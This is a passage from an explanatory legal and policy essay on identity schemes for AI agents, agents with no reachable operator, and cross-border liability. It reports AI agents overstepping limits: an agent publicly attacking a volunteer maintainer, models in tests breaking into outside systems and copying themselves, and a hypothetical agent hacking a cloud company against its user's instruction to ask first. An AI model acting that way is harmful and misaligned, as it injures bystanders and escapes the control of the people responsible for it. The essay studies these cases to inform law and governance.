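The proof in step 6 is small. The log combines the fingerprints of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. Proving that one entry belongs to a log of n entries takes about log₂(n) fingerprints, which for a billion entries is about 30, or less than a kilobyte. Changing an old entry would change the root, so anyone who had kept the earlier root could detect the change.

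The registration authority can also revoke a name without the operator's request, for example if the domain changes hands. Independent monitors compare an agent's live records with the log. If more than one monitor reports a mismatch and the authority confirms it, the authority can suppress the agent, which removes it from search services until the operator fixes the problem.

Basic registration proves only that the registrant controls a domain, so a fraudster who buys a name similar to the supplier's can register an agent under it and pass at the gold level. Every change of software is supposed to get a new version number, but the authority cannot see what runs on the operator's server, so an operator that swaps the model without reporting it keeps its certificate. Courtney and colleagues leave proof of the running software, fees and dispute handling to future work.

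### Drafts and early use

All four proposals are individual IETF drafts that no working group has adopted. Anyone can post such a draft, and it lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. The table lists the latest version of each proposal as of the summer.

| Scheme | What another party learns | IETF draft | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service | The domain and software version under which an agent is registered | April 2026, lapsed 15 October | A registry at GoDaddy, with at least one company's agent |
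| DNS-AID | Where to find an organisation's agents | May 2026, due to lapse 28 November | Free software for developers |
| DNSid | Which domain registrant answers for an agent, now or in the past | June 2026, due to lapse 31 December | Identity Digital is seeking adopters |
| Verisign's records | An agent's address, capabilities and certificate | June 2026, due to lapse 7 December | A proposal with a royalty-free licence |

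ANS is furthest along. GoDaddy opened its version to developers in November 2025, and the legal-services company LegalZoom published its first agent there the following spring (TechIntelPro, *LegalZoom and GoDaddy Partner on Agent Name Service for AI Agents*, 2026). The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, took on DNS-AID in May, with Cloudflare and GoDaddy among the first members. In June it announced plans to launch ANS as an open project too, with support from Cisco and Salesforce. Neither announcement includes the number of agents using the schemes.

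The sponsors have a commercial interest in tying agents to domain names. GoDaddy sells them, Verisign and Identity Digital run registries, and Infoblox sells software that manages them. Ihsanullah writes that DNSid works best when each agent has its own registered domain, although an organisation may put many agents under one. A company with 10,000 agents would pay for 10,000 domains if it followed this advice. Separate domains do keep one agent's problems from affecting the others, but a buyer of the service should ask whether one domain would be enough.

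### The bids for .agent

In 2026, ICANN took applications for new domain endings for the first time since 2012, at $227,000 each. Agent Community, a group of people and companies that work on AI agents, is seeking .agent through a community application. A community applicant takes priority over ordinary applicants for the same ending if ICANN's evaluators accept that it represents a real, organised community. Otherwise, the ending goes to auction among the qualified applicants. Few applicants won this priority in the 2012 round, and people who build AI agents may be too new and scattered a group to qualify easily.

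The winner could make .agent useful by choosing who can register names. The registry for .bank, for example, checks that each applicant is a bank. A .agent registry could verify every owner and reserve the right to suspend names for fraud, and its contracts would bind owners in any country. Without such conditions, a customer would learn no more from the ending than from the word "agent" in a .com name. Agent Community also has a discovery draft at the IETF, but no working group has adopted it.

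Governments have barely discussed any of this at ICANN. *DNS for Digital Identity*, a briefing from ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), covers a 45-minute session that India proposed for the March 2026 meeting. An Indian government scientist presented a service that would look up blockchain-based names alongside ordinary ones, and a permanent ownership record that would survive a name's suspension. Identity for AI agents was one use "under exploration", and the briefing does not mention .agent. The committee can still advise ICANN's board to reject an application.

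### China's split between two agencies

The Chinese system is designed to address the opposite worry, that a company that learns who owns an agent will exploit the information. He et al., who work for the company and state bodies behind the system, describe it as due for public launch in the third quarter of 2026. No law requires anyone to use it, but services may refuse agents that don't.

An individual owner verifies their identity once, through a face check with an identity service run by China's Ministry of Public Security. The ministry passes a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under the national planning agency. The owner then links each agent to that number, and SIC issues a credential showing that a verified person stands behind the agent. China's domain registry gives the agent an address that resembles an email address. When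 the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents fresh proof based on the credential, and the service keeps that proof. Companies that own agents verify their identity through the business register instead.

The ministry therefore holds the owner's name and SIC holds the agent's record, but neither has both. To trace an agent to its owner, a legal authority orders SIC to hand over the reference and then orders the ministry to identify the person. A thief who copied only one of the databases could not link owners to their agents, and shops and platforms cannot sell owners' names because they never receive them.

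The split offers much weaker protection against the state, because both agencies belong to it and no technical barrier stops an authority that can compel both. Each agency keeps its own log, but no overseer can currently combine the logs to review a complete trace, and the system does not tell owners when an authority has identified them. He and colleagues concede that a cryptographic design that requires several key-holders to cooperate would resist abuse better. They also expect a black market in straw owners, because someone who passes the face check once can link any number of agents.

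A defrauded customer cannot identify the owner without persuading the authorities to run a trace. This is hard for a customer in Shanghai and would be harder for one in Osaka.

He and colleagues also predict that the market for agents will split where the rule of law differs. In their view, a country whose courts restrain its government should refuse requests to trace an agent's owner from a country without such courts, unless the requests meet the first country's standards of due process. They name future recognition agreements between countries as the test of this prediction, and they decline to judge which side of the split China would be on.

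The prediction is plausible for tracing owners but probably too strong for recognizing credentials. Countries accept passports from governments whose extradition requests they would refuse. A shop in Munich could similarly accept a Chinese credential as evidence that a verified person owns an agent, even if German authorities refused to trace a German owner at China's request. But the credential would be much less useful to the shop if Chinese authorities never traced owners for foreign victims. Trade in cheap goods might continue even then, but large contracts would need a named company.

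### Copies, mergers and privacy

Unlike a person with a passport, an agent can run as a thousand copies at once, all with the same name and key. Under ANS, all the copies of version 1.5.0 behind support.example.com have the same identity. In the Chinese system, helper agents that a main agent creates can share its key, so a signature identifies the group but not the member that acted. A shared identity is enough to find the owner, who answers for all the agents, but an engineer can't use it to tell which copy went wrong.

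*IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information about the underlying system, such as its safety certificates. An investigator could then tell whether a fault was confined to one session or present in every copy. Most of these identifiers would last only minutes, so it would make sense to combine them with a permanent one for the owner.

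Someone who copies the model cannot sign under its name without the secret key. If they also take the key, outsiders cannot tell the copy from the original. To handle this case, DNSid gives the owner a separate key that can revoke the agent's identity even after the owner has lost control of the agent.

Identifying agents is harder when they merge, as when two companies combine their purchasing agents' instructions and memories into one new agent. Under DNSid, a replacement identity starts with no history, and the current draft has no way to transfer responsibility between owners while keeping the old record. A company could therefore escape a bad record by merging its agent with one that has a good record. One remedy would be to list both predecessors in the new record and keep each former owner liable for what its agent did before the merger. Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein,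 in *How to Count AIs* (2026), propose a more radical remedy, a new legal entity called an algorithmic corporation. Agents would act through this entity, and claimants could sue it without having to establish which copy of an agent did what.

A permanent public identifier can also harm privacy, because it lets services compare records and build a profile of an agent that may reveal its owner. For example, the appointments an agent books for a family would soon show whose agent it is. Researchers have proposed credentials that give a person a different pseudonym on each website, which prevents such comparisons. But if agents had them, a shop in Berlin that caught an agent cheating could not warn a shop in Nairobi, which would know the agent by another name. The issuer could solve this by cancelling all of an owner's pseudonyms at once. SIC has a similar power over all the agents of one owner,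 but may use it only when an authorised government agency makes a formal request. He and colleagues acknowledge that the rules do not yet settle which agencies may ask or how an owner could appeal.

### A revoked name and three defrauded customers

Suppose the Brazilian firm's agent, registered with ANS as sales.example.com, takes $2,000 deposits from buyers in Japan, Germany and Kenya for parts the firm does not have. The German buyer complains to the registration authority. The ANS draft has no procedure for fraud complaints, so assume the authority's own contract forbids fraud and the authority revokes the agent's registration within a week. The effect of the revocation depends on how each party deals with the agent.

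| Who deals with the agent | What happens after revocation |
|---|---|
| Purchasing agents that check the log before each order | They refuse to trade |
| Search services that follow the log | They drop the agent from their results |
| Software that checks only the website certificate | It refuses if it looks for cancelled certificates, which much software does not |
| People who deal with the agent by email or chat | They carry on, unaware of the revocation |
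| Suppliers that know the agent by an account number | They carry on until someone tells them |
| The firm's bank, server host and model developer | They may act if the authority alerts them, but nothing happens automatically |
| Companies that rely on DNSid or the Chinese credential | Their records do not show the revocation |

None of the three buyers gets a deposit back. Revocation may even hurt them if the firm responds by shutting down the agent and deleting its messages. The log still shows which domain the agent used and when, and, if the firm supplied a Legal Entity Identifier, which company to pursue in Brazil.

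The firm can keep selling by email without a registered name. It can also register a new domain and a new agent the same afternoon, or join another scheme that has no record of the complaint. If the firm takes in $6,000 before each revocation and a new name costs $10, losing the name is a minor business expense. Revocation can deter fraud only if a new identity costs more than the fraud brings in before the old one is revoked.

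There are better ways to make starting again harder than raising the price of the name, which would punish honest firms. A marketplace could cap the deposits a newly registered agent may take until it has six months of completed orders. Registration authorities could require a company identifier, so that complaints could still be linked to the firm after it changed domains. The firm could still set up another company or pay someone to act as its owner, but that takes time and leaves another person for the police to question.

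### Can an agent do without a name?

In slides promoting ANS, GoDaddy (2026) describes a family whose AI travel agent takes their money and disappears, and presents naming as a large part of the answer. ANS would help if the family's own software refused any agent without a verified owner and a record of past bookings. But a registry of named agents would not protect a family that was willing to pay an unnamed one.

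Every scheme here faces the same objection, that an agent without a name loses nothing unless others refuse to deal with it, whereas a ship without a nationality loses its protection from boarding on the high seas. DNSid is voluntary for operators and for the people who deal with them, and Ihsanullah notes that the absence of a record does not prove that nobody is responsible for an agent. The law does not yet make identification compulsory either. Courtney and colleagues read article 50 of the EU AI Act as a step towards compulsory agent identity, but the article requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, not that they know who runs it.

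Email is the closest precedent. Methods for proving which domain sent a message had existed for years, but many senders ignored them. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use them. Google later reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users had fallen by 65%. Two companies could bring about this change because few bulk senders can do without access to both companies' users. Forging a bank's address became harder, but spam continued because spammers can prove ownership of a domain as easily as anyone else.

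Agents will probably follow a similar course. A single shop that refuses unnamed agents loses sales to its competitors, so the pressure to identify agents will have to come from companies that sellers cannot easily leave. Card networks are the most likely source, because banks already have to know their customers and the networks have to deal with some of the trouble when a payment goes wrong. In October 2025 Visa introduced a protocol that lets approved shopping agents sign their requests to merchants. If card networks required something like it, the Brazilian firm's agent could still communicate with anyone, but it would struggle to collect a deposit by card.

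Even if no one is required to use them, names let honest operators distinguish their agents from imitations, provided that customers know the right domain. This is most of what the four schemes can deliver today. A general ban on unnamed agents would go much further than preventing fraud requires, because an agent that looks up a museum's opening hours has no need to reveal its owner. Chan and colleagues suggest concentrating on agents that can do serious damage, such as those that move money or contact people. A company could bar the payment agent with $50,000 to wire from paying any agent whose owner it has not verified.

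## AI agents with no operator within reach

A company that checks an agent's owner before paying the agent assumes that the owner registered truthfully and that some court or police force can act against that owner. Both assumptions may be false. An operator can hide, or live in a state that will not act, and a system can become impossible for anyone to stop.

### What had happened by late 2026

Hidden operators are already a practical problem. In February 2026 an AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to Matplotlib, a widely used software library. The agent's operator later contacted him anonymously. The harm was small, but someone defrauded by such an agent would have the same trouble finding someone to sue.

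Operators backed by a government have done more damage. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. Foreign prosecutors have little hope of extraditing anyone from China for the attacks. Anthropic could at least close the group's accounts, because Claude ran on computers the company controlled. A developer could not have cut the group off this way if the group had downloaded a published model.

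By early December 2026, nobody had publicly documented an AI agent that no one could stop, but the prospect is no longer remote. In controlled tests, models have broken into other computers and copied themselves there. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) warns, citing research that Anthropic published in October, that models may soon replicate without access to data centres.

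The nearest thing to a real case came to light in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had entered outside organisations' systems. The operator was identifiable each time, because the companies were testing their own models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes the disclosures as raising new questions about how laboratories secure their tests. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

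Even when a system's operator is known, the operator may not know what the system has done. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. Anthropic was the only party able to explain the intrusion, and it had been unaware of it for about seven months.

### A lawsuit against an organisation with no address

Courts have already dealt with people who tried to run software without anyone in charge. Most of the cases concern smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically.

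From June 2019 the American company bZeroX offered software that let the public bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money, but it lacked the registration that American law requires. In August 2021 it transferred control of the software to the Ooki DAO. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, typically has no office or directors, and people who hold its tokens vote on what its software should do. The CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, sued the DAO in 2022. According to the CFTC (2023), the founders wanted to operate "without legal accountability".

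The regulator delivered the court papers through a help chat box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. Nobody appeared to defend the case. On 8 June 2023 Judge William Orrick entered a default judgment, holding that the DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" that could break the law. He imposed a penalty of $643,542 and permanently banned the DAO from trading and registering.

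According to Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023), the judge treated Ooki DAO as responsible for the software because its token holders controlled the keys that governed the program and so could have changed how it worked. He also ordered the website's removal, because the public needed the site to use the software and the injunction might otherwise have had no effect. The Block's *CFTC wins Ooki DAO case* (2023) quotes the order as covering web hosts and domain-name companies only "in the United States", and the site was still online five days later.

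The order could not remove the smart contracts from the blockchain, which no web host controls. It imposed nothing on people who had only traded. Token holders faced more risk, because some American states may treat an association like the DAO as a partnership whose members each owe its debts. The regulator had already held the founders liable in a separate order, both as controllers of bZeroX and as members of the DAO. Nobody contested the DAO's status at trial, so a later court could view it differently.

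### Code that nobody can change

Ooki's token holders could change their software, but the developers of Tornado Cash deliberately gave up that ability. Tornado Cash is a "mixer", a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user pays, say, 100 ether into a pool and gets a password. Anyone with the password can later withdraw 100 ether to a different account. If many people use the pool, an observer can't tell which deposit the money came from.

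Tornado Cash's developers uploaded the service to the Ethereum blockchain in 2019. In 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, they permanently removed their power to alter or delete at least twenty of its contracts, including the pools. Members of the Tornado Cash DAO can vote only on optional features.

North Korean hackers laundered stolen money through Tornado Cash's pools, and in August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the service, barring Americans from dealing with it. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Crypto privacy after sanctions* finds that daily transactions on the main version fell by 97% afterward. The sanctions heavily affected lawful users, who had accounted for about 70% of the volume by one estimate the paper cites. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used the service to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers.

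Criminals were harder to deter. *Regulating decentralized systems* (2024), a working paper from the Swiss National Bank, found that transactions and the range of users fell lastingly, but that net flows into most pools recovered and exceeded their earlier level. These findings could both be true if a few large depositors replaced many small ones. A later analysis that the Cambridge researchers cite found that attackers had kept using the service.

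Almeida and five other users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for them. In *Van Loon v. TREA*, Judge Don Willett (2024) reasoned that the sanctions law lets the government block foreigners' "property", and that property must be something a person can own. Nobody could own the pools, because nobody could change them, switch them off or keep others from using them. The Treasury argued that the code was a contract or a service. The court replied that a contract needs a second party, and that the code was a tool for providing a service rather than a service itself. The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which, unlike the pools, has an owner who can unplug it.

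The ruling interpreted one American statute, which Congress could amend, and covered only code that nobody controls. The government can still sanction the people behind a service, and the court indicated that developers may own contracts they can still disconnect. Willett also noted that the sanctions had never physically stopped the North Koreans from withdrawing their money.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury did not appeal. It took Tornado Cash off the list on 21 March 2025 and argued in its *Notice* (2025) to the trial court that this made the case moot. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) explains that the Treasury presented the removal as a choice, citing "novel legal and policy issues". The pools still work, and their busiest day of 2026 was 23 July, when they received 968 deposits worth about $57 million, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest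 Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026). One thief sent $44 million of that in under two hours.

### Prosecuting the authors

American prosecutors had meanwhile charged two of Tornado Cash's developers, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the business moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds (*Tornado Cash Founder Roman Storm Knowingly Operated a Money Transmitting Business*).

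Storm argued that he had no control over the software when criminals used it. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports him, quotes the judge as saying that the "stability of the verdict is very much in play". Storm asked for an acquittal in September 2025, and the judge heard argument the following April. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the motion was still undecided on 25 August 2026, when the judge set a retrial on the two open charges for 26 April 2027. Those charges carry up to 40 years in prison.

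Whether each developer was arrested depended on where he was. American officers arrested Storm in the United States. Police in the Netherlands arrested a third developer, Alexey Pertsev, and a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering. Willkie (2025) cites reports that he was appealing. Semenov is still at large and under American sanctions. None of this affected the pools, so prosecution may deter future developers but cannot fix software that has already been released.

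### How an AI agent differs from a smart contract

An abandoned AI agent should usually be easier to stop than Tornado Cash. A smart contract keeps running because thousands of independent computers run it and each user pays a small fee for the work. An agent with a capable model needs expensive processors that someone has to keep paying for. If the vanished Brazilian firm had prepaid for three months of servers, its agent would stop in the fourth month unless it could earn or steal enough money to pay for more. This safeguard weakens as models become cheaper to run, and it barely applies to a small model on a spare laptop.

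The servers that run an agent also have an owner. Willett's reasoning might complicate sanctions against a freely copied model, but it would not prevent a court from ordering a hosting company to switch off a server.

In other respects an agent is harder to govern. The Tornado Cash pools do nothing until a user makes a deposit or enters a password, so a government can discourage their use by threatening users. An agent may choose its own next step, and its victims are not its users. Threatening its developer may not help either. Storm and his colleagues kept adding features around the pools after they gave up control of them. A developer that only published a model would have a stronger argument that it had no part in what followed. Storm's lawyers have also cited a recent Supreme Court ruling that the internet provider Cox was not liable for customers who used its service for piracy.

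### Treating an ownerless agent like a stateless ship or a pirate

If nobody is responsible for an AI agent, any state could be allowed to act against it, as the law of the sea allows with some ships. Under article 110 of UNCLOS, a navy may board a ship it suspects is stateless, check its papers and, if still suspicious, examine the ship further. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the boarding state must pay for any loss. The article does not specify what happens to a ship that really is stateless. The United States claims jurisdiction over all such ships, while some other governments want a further link between the ship and their state before they seize it.

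Article 105 of UNCLOS goes further against pirates by allowing any state to seize a pirate ship on the high seas, or in any other place outside every state's jurisdiction, arrest the people aboard and try them in its own courts. UNCLOS defines piracy as violence, detention or robbery for private ends, generally by the people on one ship against another.

| | Ship without nationality | Pirate ship | AI agent with no known operator |
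|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is | The high seas | The high seas or another place outside every state's jurisdiction | Usually on servers in some state's territory |
| Who may act | Any state's warships or authorised government ships | The same | The host state, or the hosting company under its contract |
| What they could seize | The ship, though states disagree about when | The ship and the property on board | A server that may also hold other customers' data, or one copy of the software |
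| Whom they could try | The crew, for offences that the boarding state's law covers | The people aboard | Nobody, until someone finds the operator |

The comparison with stateless ships fails mainly because of territory. Boarding a stateless ship does not violate any other state's sovereignty. But a state that enters a server in Dublin over the internet is acting in Ireland, much as if it had sent an officer there, even if the agent on that server has no owner.

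Universal jurisdiction of the kind that covers pirates would add little, for a different reason. It lets states prosecute crimes they have no connection to, but Japan already has a connection to the fraud over machine parts and still doesn't have the defendant. A universal offence would matter only if the operator turned up in an unconnected country that preferred holding a trial to extraditing. Even then, that country would be allowed to prosecute but not required to. In 2011 Jack Lang, a UN adviser, reported that nine in ten suspected pirates caught by navies off Somalia went free.

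Police have occasionally intervened directly on computers in other countries. In 2019 French police took over a server in France that controlled Retadup, a malicious program, and used it to make about 850,000 infected computers, most of them in Latin America, delete the program. The governments concerned probably had not all agreed in advance, but the operation helped the computers' owners and destroyed nothing of theirs. It also depended on Retadup having one control server in France, and an agent that makes its own decisions may have no control server.

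The analogy works better for hardware at sea. A navy could board and disconnect a floating data centre that counted as a ship and had no flag. Article 109 of UNCLOS, a lesser-known rule written in response to the "pirate" radio ships of the 1960s, fits computing more closely. It lets any state where people can receive an unauthorised broadcast from the high seas arrest and prosecute those responsible. The article applies only to radio and television for the general public, but a treaty could extend the idea to data centres at sea. If an agent running on one were defrauding a state's people, that state could then stop it without waiting for a flag state to act.

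Under article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship without nationality loses its protection against boarding by foreign warships. States could apply the same principle to AI agents with no verifiable owner. A government could let hosting companies suspend such agents and preserve their records, without owing anyone compensation if they act in good faith. This would add to the control that intermediaries already have and leave enforcement with the state where the servers are located.

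### What the state hosting the servers owes

That state also has its own duties. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Nobody established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The Court said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

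The same judgment limits self-help. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel without Albania's consent, partly to collect the mines as evidence. The Court held that this violated Albanian sovereignty.

A state that hosts an AI agent has a duty of due diligence, like that of a state sponsoring a seabed contractor, except that the host state may never have heard of the operator. It does not have to inspect every server in advance. Suppose an untraceable agent on Irish servers is disabling the computers of public hospitals in Japan. Once Japan sends Ireland the server's address and convincing evidence, Ireland knows about the harm and can order the hosting company to disconnect the machine and keep its records. If Ireland did nothing, it would probably be in breach. If it acted promptly but the agent had already moved to Singapore, Ireland would have met its duty,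 and Japan would have to repeat the process with Singapore.

The duty protects the rights of states, so a single victim's lost deposit on machine parts would probably not trigger it. Governments also disagree about whether it binds them online. Several European states say it does, but the United States has said it does not see enough state practice to support a general obligation. In 2015 a UN group of experts recommended it only as a voluntary norm.

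Where this duty applies, a state that shelters an operator is breaking it, but the law offers few ways to make the state comply. In January 2022 Russia arrested fourteen suspected members of REvil, a group that extorted money by locking up companies' data, and said it had acted at the request of the United States. A few weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and its cooperation with the United States collapsed.

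The victim state may respond with countermeasures, otherwise unlawful acts that international law permits against a state that has breached its obligations. Japan could in principle disable the servers remotely if Ireland refused to act. It would normally have to demand compliance first and keep its response proportionate, and it would have to be right about which servers were involved and whether Ireland had breached its obligations. Few governments would take that risk against a major military power.

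### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Each of these remedies comes after the operator has vanished or refused to help. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes designing agents in advance to carry out their instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. It covers agents that states deploy, for example in logistics, intelligence or the armed forces, and leaves private operators' agents for later work.

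Designing AI agents to refuse orders that a treaty forbids is meant to make AI treaties easier to sign. A government that promises not to use its agents for certain attacks must convince its rivals that it is keeping the promise, but letting them watch its agents at work could expose secrets. Rivals might accept less monitoring if the agents themselves refused forbidden orders.

Suppose two states agree that their agents will not attack each other's electricity supply, and an officer orders an agent to disable the computers at a foreign port. The agent has to find out whether those computers also control power to the nearby city, decide whether the treaty covers them, and refuse if it does. It must reach the same answer if the officer splits the order into harmless-looking steps. Developers already train models to follow written principles, which the paper treats as evidence that agents could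 be made to follow treaties. A rival government would also have to verify that the agent in service was the one it had tested, and that nobody had since retrained it or removed the treaty from its instructions.

The paper's main legal condition is that the agent's acts should count as those of the state that deployed it, under an updated reading of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. Otherwise, a government could blame a breach on its software. The agent would not need legal personality.

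States must also settle how the agent should interpret the treaty. It could apply the ordinary rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which start from the usual meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The states could instead write special rules and set up a tribunal for disputes. I think they would need the tribunal in either case, because in the port example two competent agents could disagree about the computers, and neither state would accept the other's agent as judge.

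The scheme binds only agents whose makers comply. A state that intends to break the treaty can deploy a second agent without the restriction, and a criminal would never install the restriction at all. Someone who copies a compliant model's weights may be able to train the restriction out. Blycha and colleagues propose a related system in which a registry ties each agent to a legally responsible person and software checks the agent's acts against the law as the agent runs. They list participants outside the framework as one of its limits.

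The restriction is still useful if a compliant government loses control of its own agent, because the agent would keep refusing forbidden acts when no one could give it orders. Governments could also extend the idea to companies by allowing only treaty-following agents into their markets. This would give firms that sell openly a reason to comply, but not operators who are already hiding, since they have no market access to lose.

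## Compensation for harm that crosses borders

A restriction built into an AI agent may prevent harm, but it does not compensate people the agent has already harmed. The Japanese buyer of the missing machine parts still wants the deposit back. If the Brazilian firm that ran the agent is real and has money, suing it could be worthwhile.

### Which court, and whose law

The buyer would rather sue in Japan than in Brazil. Japanese courts hear contract claims against a foreign company if it had to perform the contract in Japan, for example by delivering parts to Osaka. They also hear claims over wrongful acts abroad that caused harm in Japan, unless the harm there was not ordinarily foreseeable. The firm could hardly call harm in Japan unforeseeable if it had accepted the deposit and a delivery address there.

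The applicable law depends on how the buyer frames the claim. If the buyer sues under the contract and it names no law, a Japanese court would presume that the law of the seller's country, Brazil, governs it. If the buyer sues over a wrongful act, such as a misleading promise, the court would normally start with the law of the place where the harm occurred, which is probably Japan.

EU law starts with a similar rule. Under the Rome II Regulation, courts decide most non-contractual claims by the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the defendant acted or where the indirect consequences fell. A court can apply another country's law if the case is manifestly more closely connected with that country. The rule works well for a car crash but less well for financial loss, which has no obvious location. Mondaq's *The digital dice roll* describes the *Kronhofer* case, in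 which the EU's Court of Justice located an investor's loss in the country of the investment account rather than the investor's home country.

The court took a different approach in *Wunner*, a January 2026 case about online gambling. Its press release, CJEU's *Online games of chance* (2026), describes an Austrian resident who lost money at an online casino. The casino's operator, a Maltese company, was licensed in Malta but not in Austria. When the company went into liquidation, the gambler sued its two directors personally. They argued that Maltese law applied and did not make directors liable to a company's creditors. The court held that the gambler had suffered the damage in Austria, although the money had gone to a Maltese bank account. It reasoned that online games have no clear physical location and that Austria's ban on unlicensed gambling protected players there.

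*CJEU* (2026), a commentary from the European Association of Private International Law, notes that the ruling raises questions about how limited liability fits with directors' liability for wrongs in cross-border cases. The ruling means that victims of AI agents could still seek compensation from a bankrupt company's directors, if the law of the victims' own country makes directors liable. But the gambler could rely on a specific Austrian ban. A German buyer cheated over machine parts would have no equivalent ban to rely on, and a court might go back to considering which account the money was in.

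Many victims will have lost too little to sue alone. Chambers' *Jurisdiction in the digital marketplace* covers a Dutch action against Apple on behalf of app users across the Netherlands. The Court of Justice allowed a single Dutch court to hear all the claims. An association could bring the same kind of action against a company whose agent had taken small deposits from thousands of people.

### Whom to sue

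Solicitors Journal explains that an AI agent cannot be sued because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. The buyer has four possible defendants.

| Possible defendant | Basis for a claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The Brazilian firm | It broke the contract, or its agent's promise misled the buyer | Collecting the money in Brazil |
| The firm's directors | Some laws make directors personally liable for certain wrongs | Showing that such a law applies and that they broke it |
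| The Canadian developer | It designed or tested the model carelessly | It has no contract with the buyer, and the loss is purely financial |
| The Irish host | It ignored a warning about the agent | It normally does not know what the agent promises |

The firm is the best party to sue because a contract claim does not depend on why the agent made the promise. The firm might still argue that the agent's mistake should not bind it. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market rate. The court asked what the programmer knew when writing the software. That test suits software that follows fixed rules better than an agent that may make choices its programmer never considered.

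If the firm is bankrupt, the buyer has to claim against a company further up the supply chain and usually has to prove fault. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement published in July 2026, covers unintended harm. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. But Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the statement, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the developer of a general-purpose model will usually not be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Courts will therefore have to decide what is foreseeable when developers advertise an agent as able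 to do almost anything.

The statement is more helpful on the false promise itself. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that English courts would probably treat what a chatbot says as coming from the firm that presented the chatbot as speaking with its authority. The buyer could then sue the firm for negligent misstatement. Fraud would be harder to prove, because a person must have known that the promise was false or not cared whether it was true. If a defendant failed to keep records of what happened, a court could treat the claimant's evidence more generously. This would discourage a firm from deleting an agent's logs, at least if it expected to be sued in England.

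None of this gives the buyer much chance of compensation from the developer. English negligence law rarely compensates for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant, and the Canadian company has never heard of the buyer.

### When nobody expected the harm

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), discusses a harder case. Alice asks her AI agent to book a popular class that opens at midnight. The file with her card details is offline, so the agent hacks the cloud company that stores it. This disrupts the company's service and exposes documents belonging to other customers, some of whom become victims of identity theft. Alice had told the agent to ask before doing anything with a high impact. The agent's recorded reasoning mentions this instruction, but also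 that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

The working group of more than 20 people, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, did not agree on who should pay. Everyone involved might have taken reasonable care. A negligence claim normally requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happens. For example, a company that runs a trading agent can foresee financial losses even if it never imagined that the agent would steal. But the harm in Alice's case was harder to foresee, because hacking a cloud company has little to do with booking a class. Some members replied that everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, so companies that release them accept the risk. That argument became more persuasive two months later, after the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic about their tests.

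The group also considered strict liability, under which the victim would not have to prove fault. One company, chosen for its wealth or its closeness to the victim, could pay first and then recover shares from the others. Some in the group objected that strict liability would treat careful and careless developers alike and expose companies to unlimited claims. A compromise would be to cap the compensation or to apply strict liability only to high-risk uses. The paper leaves claims involving other countries' laws to future work.

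The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, a victim may be able to claim from an importer or authorised representative inside it, which removes the need to collect abroad. But the directive covers only individuals who suffer injury, damage to property or the loss of private data, so a business that lost a deposit could not claim under it.

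### Collecting the money abroad

Suppose the buyer wins in Tokyo and needs to enforce the judgment abroad. HCCH's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), usually called the Hague Judgments Convention, was designed for such cases. Courts in one member state must enforce an eligible judgment from another without reconsidering who was right. They may refuse only on limited grounds, such as fraud, inadequate notice to the defendant or a serious conflict with public policy.

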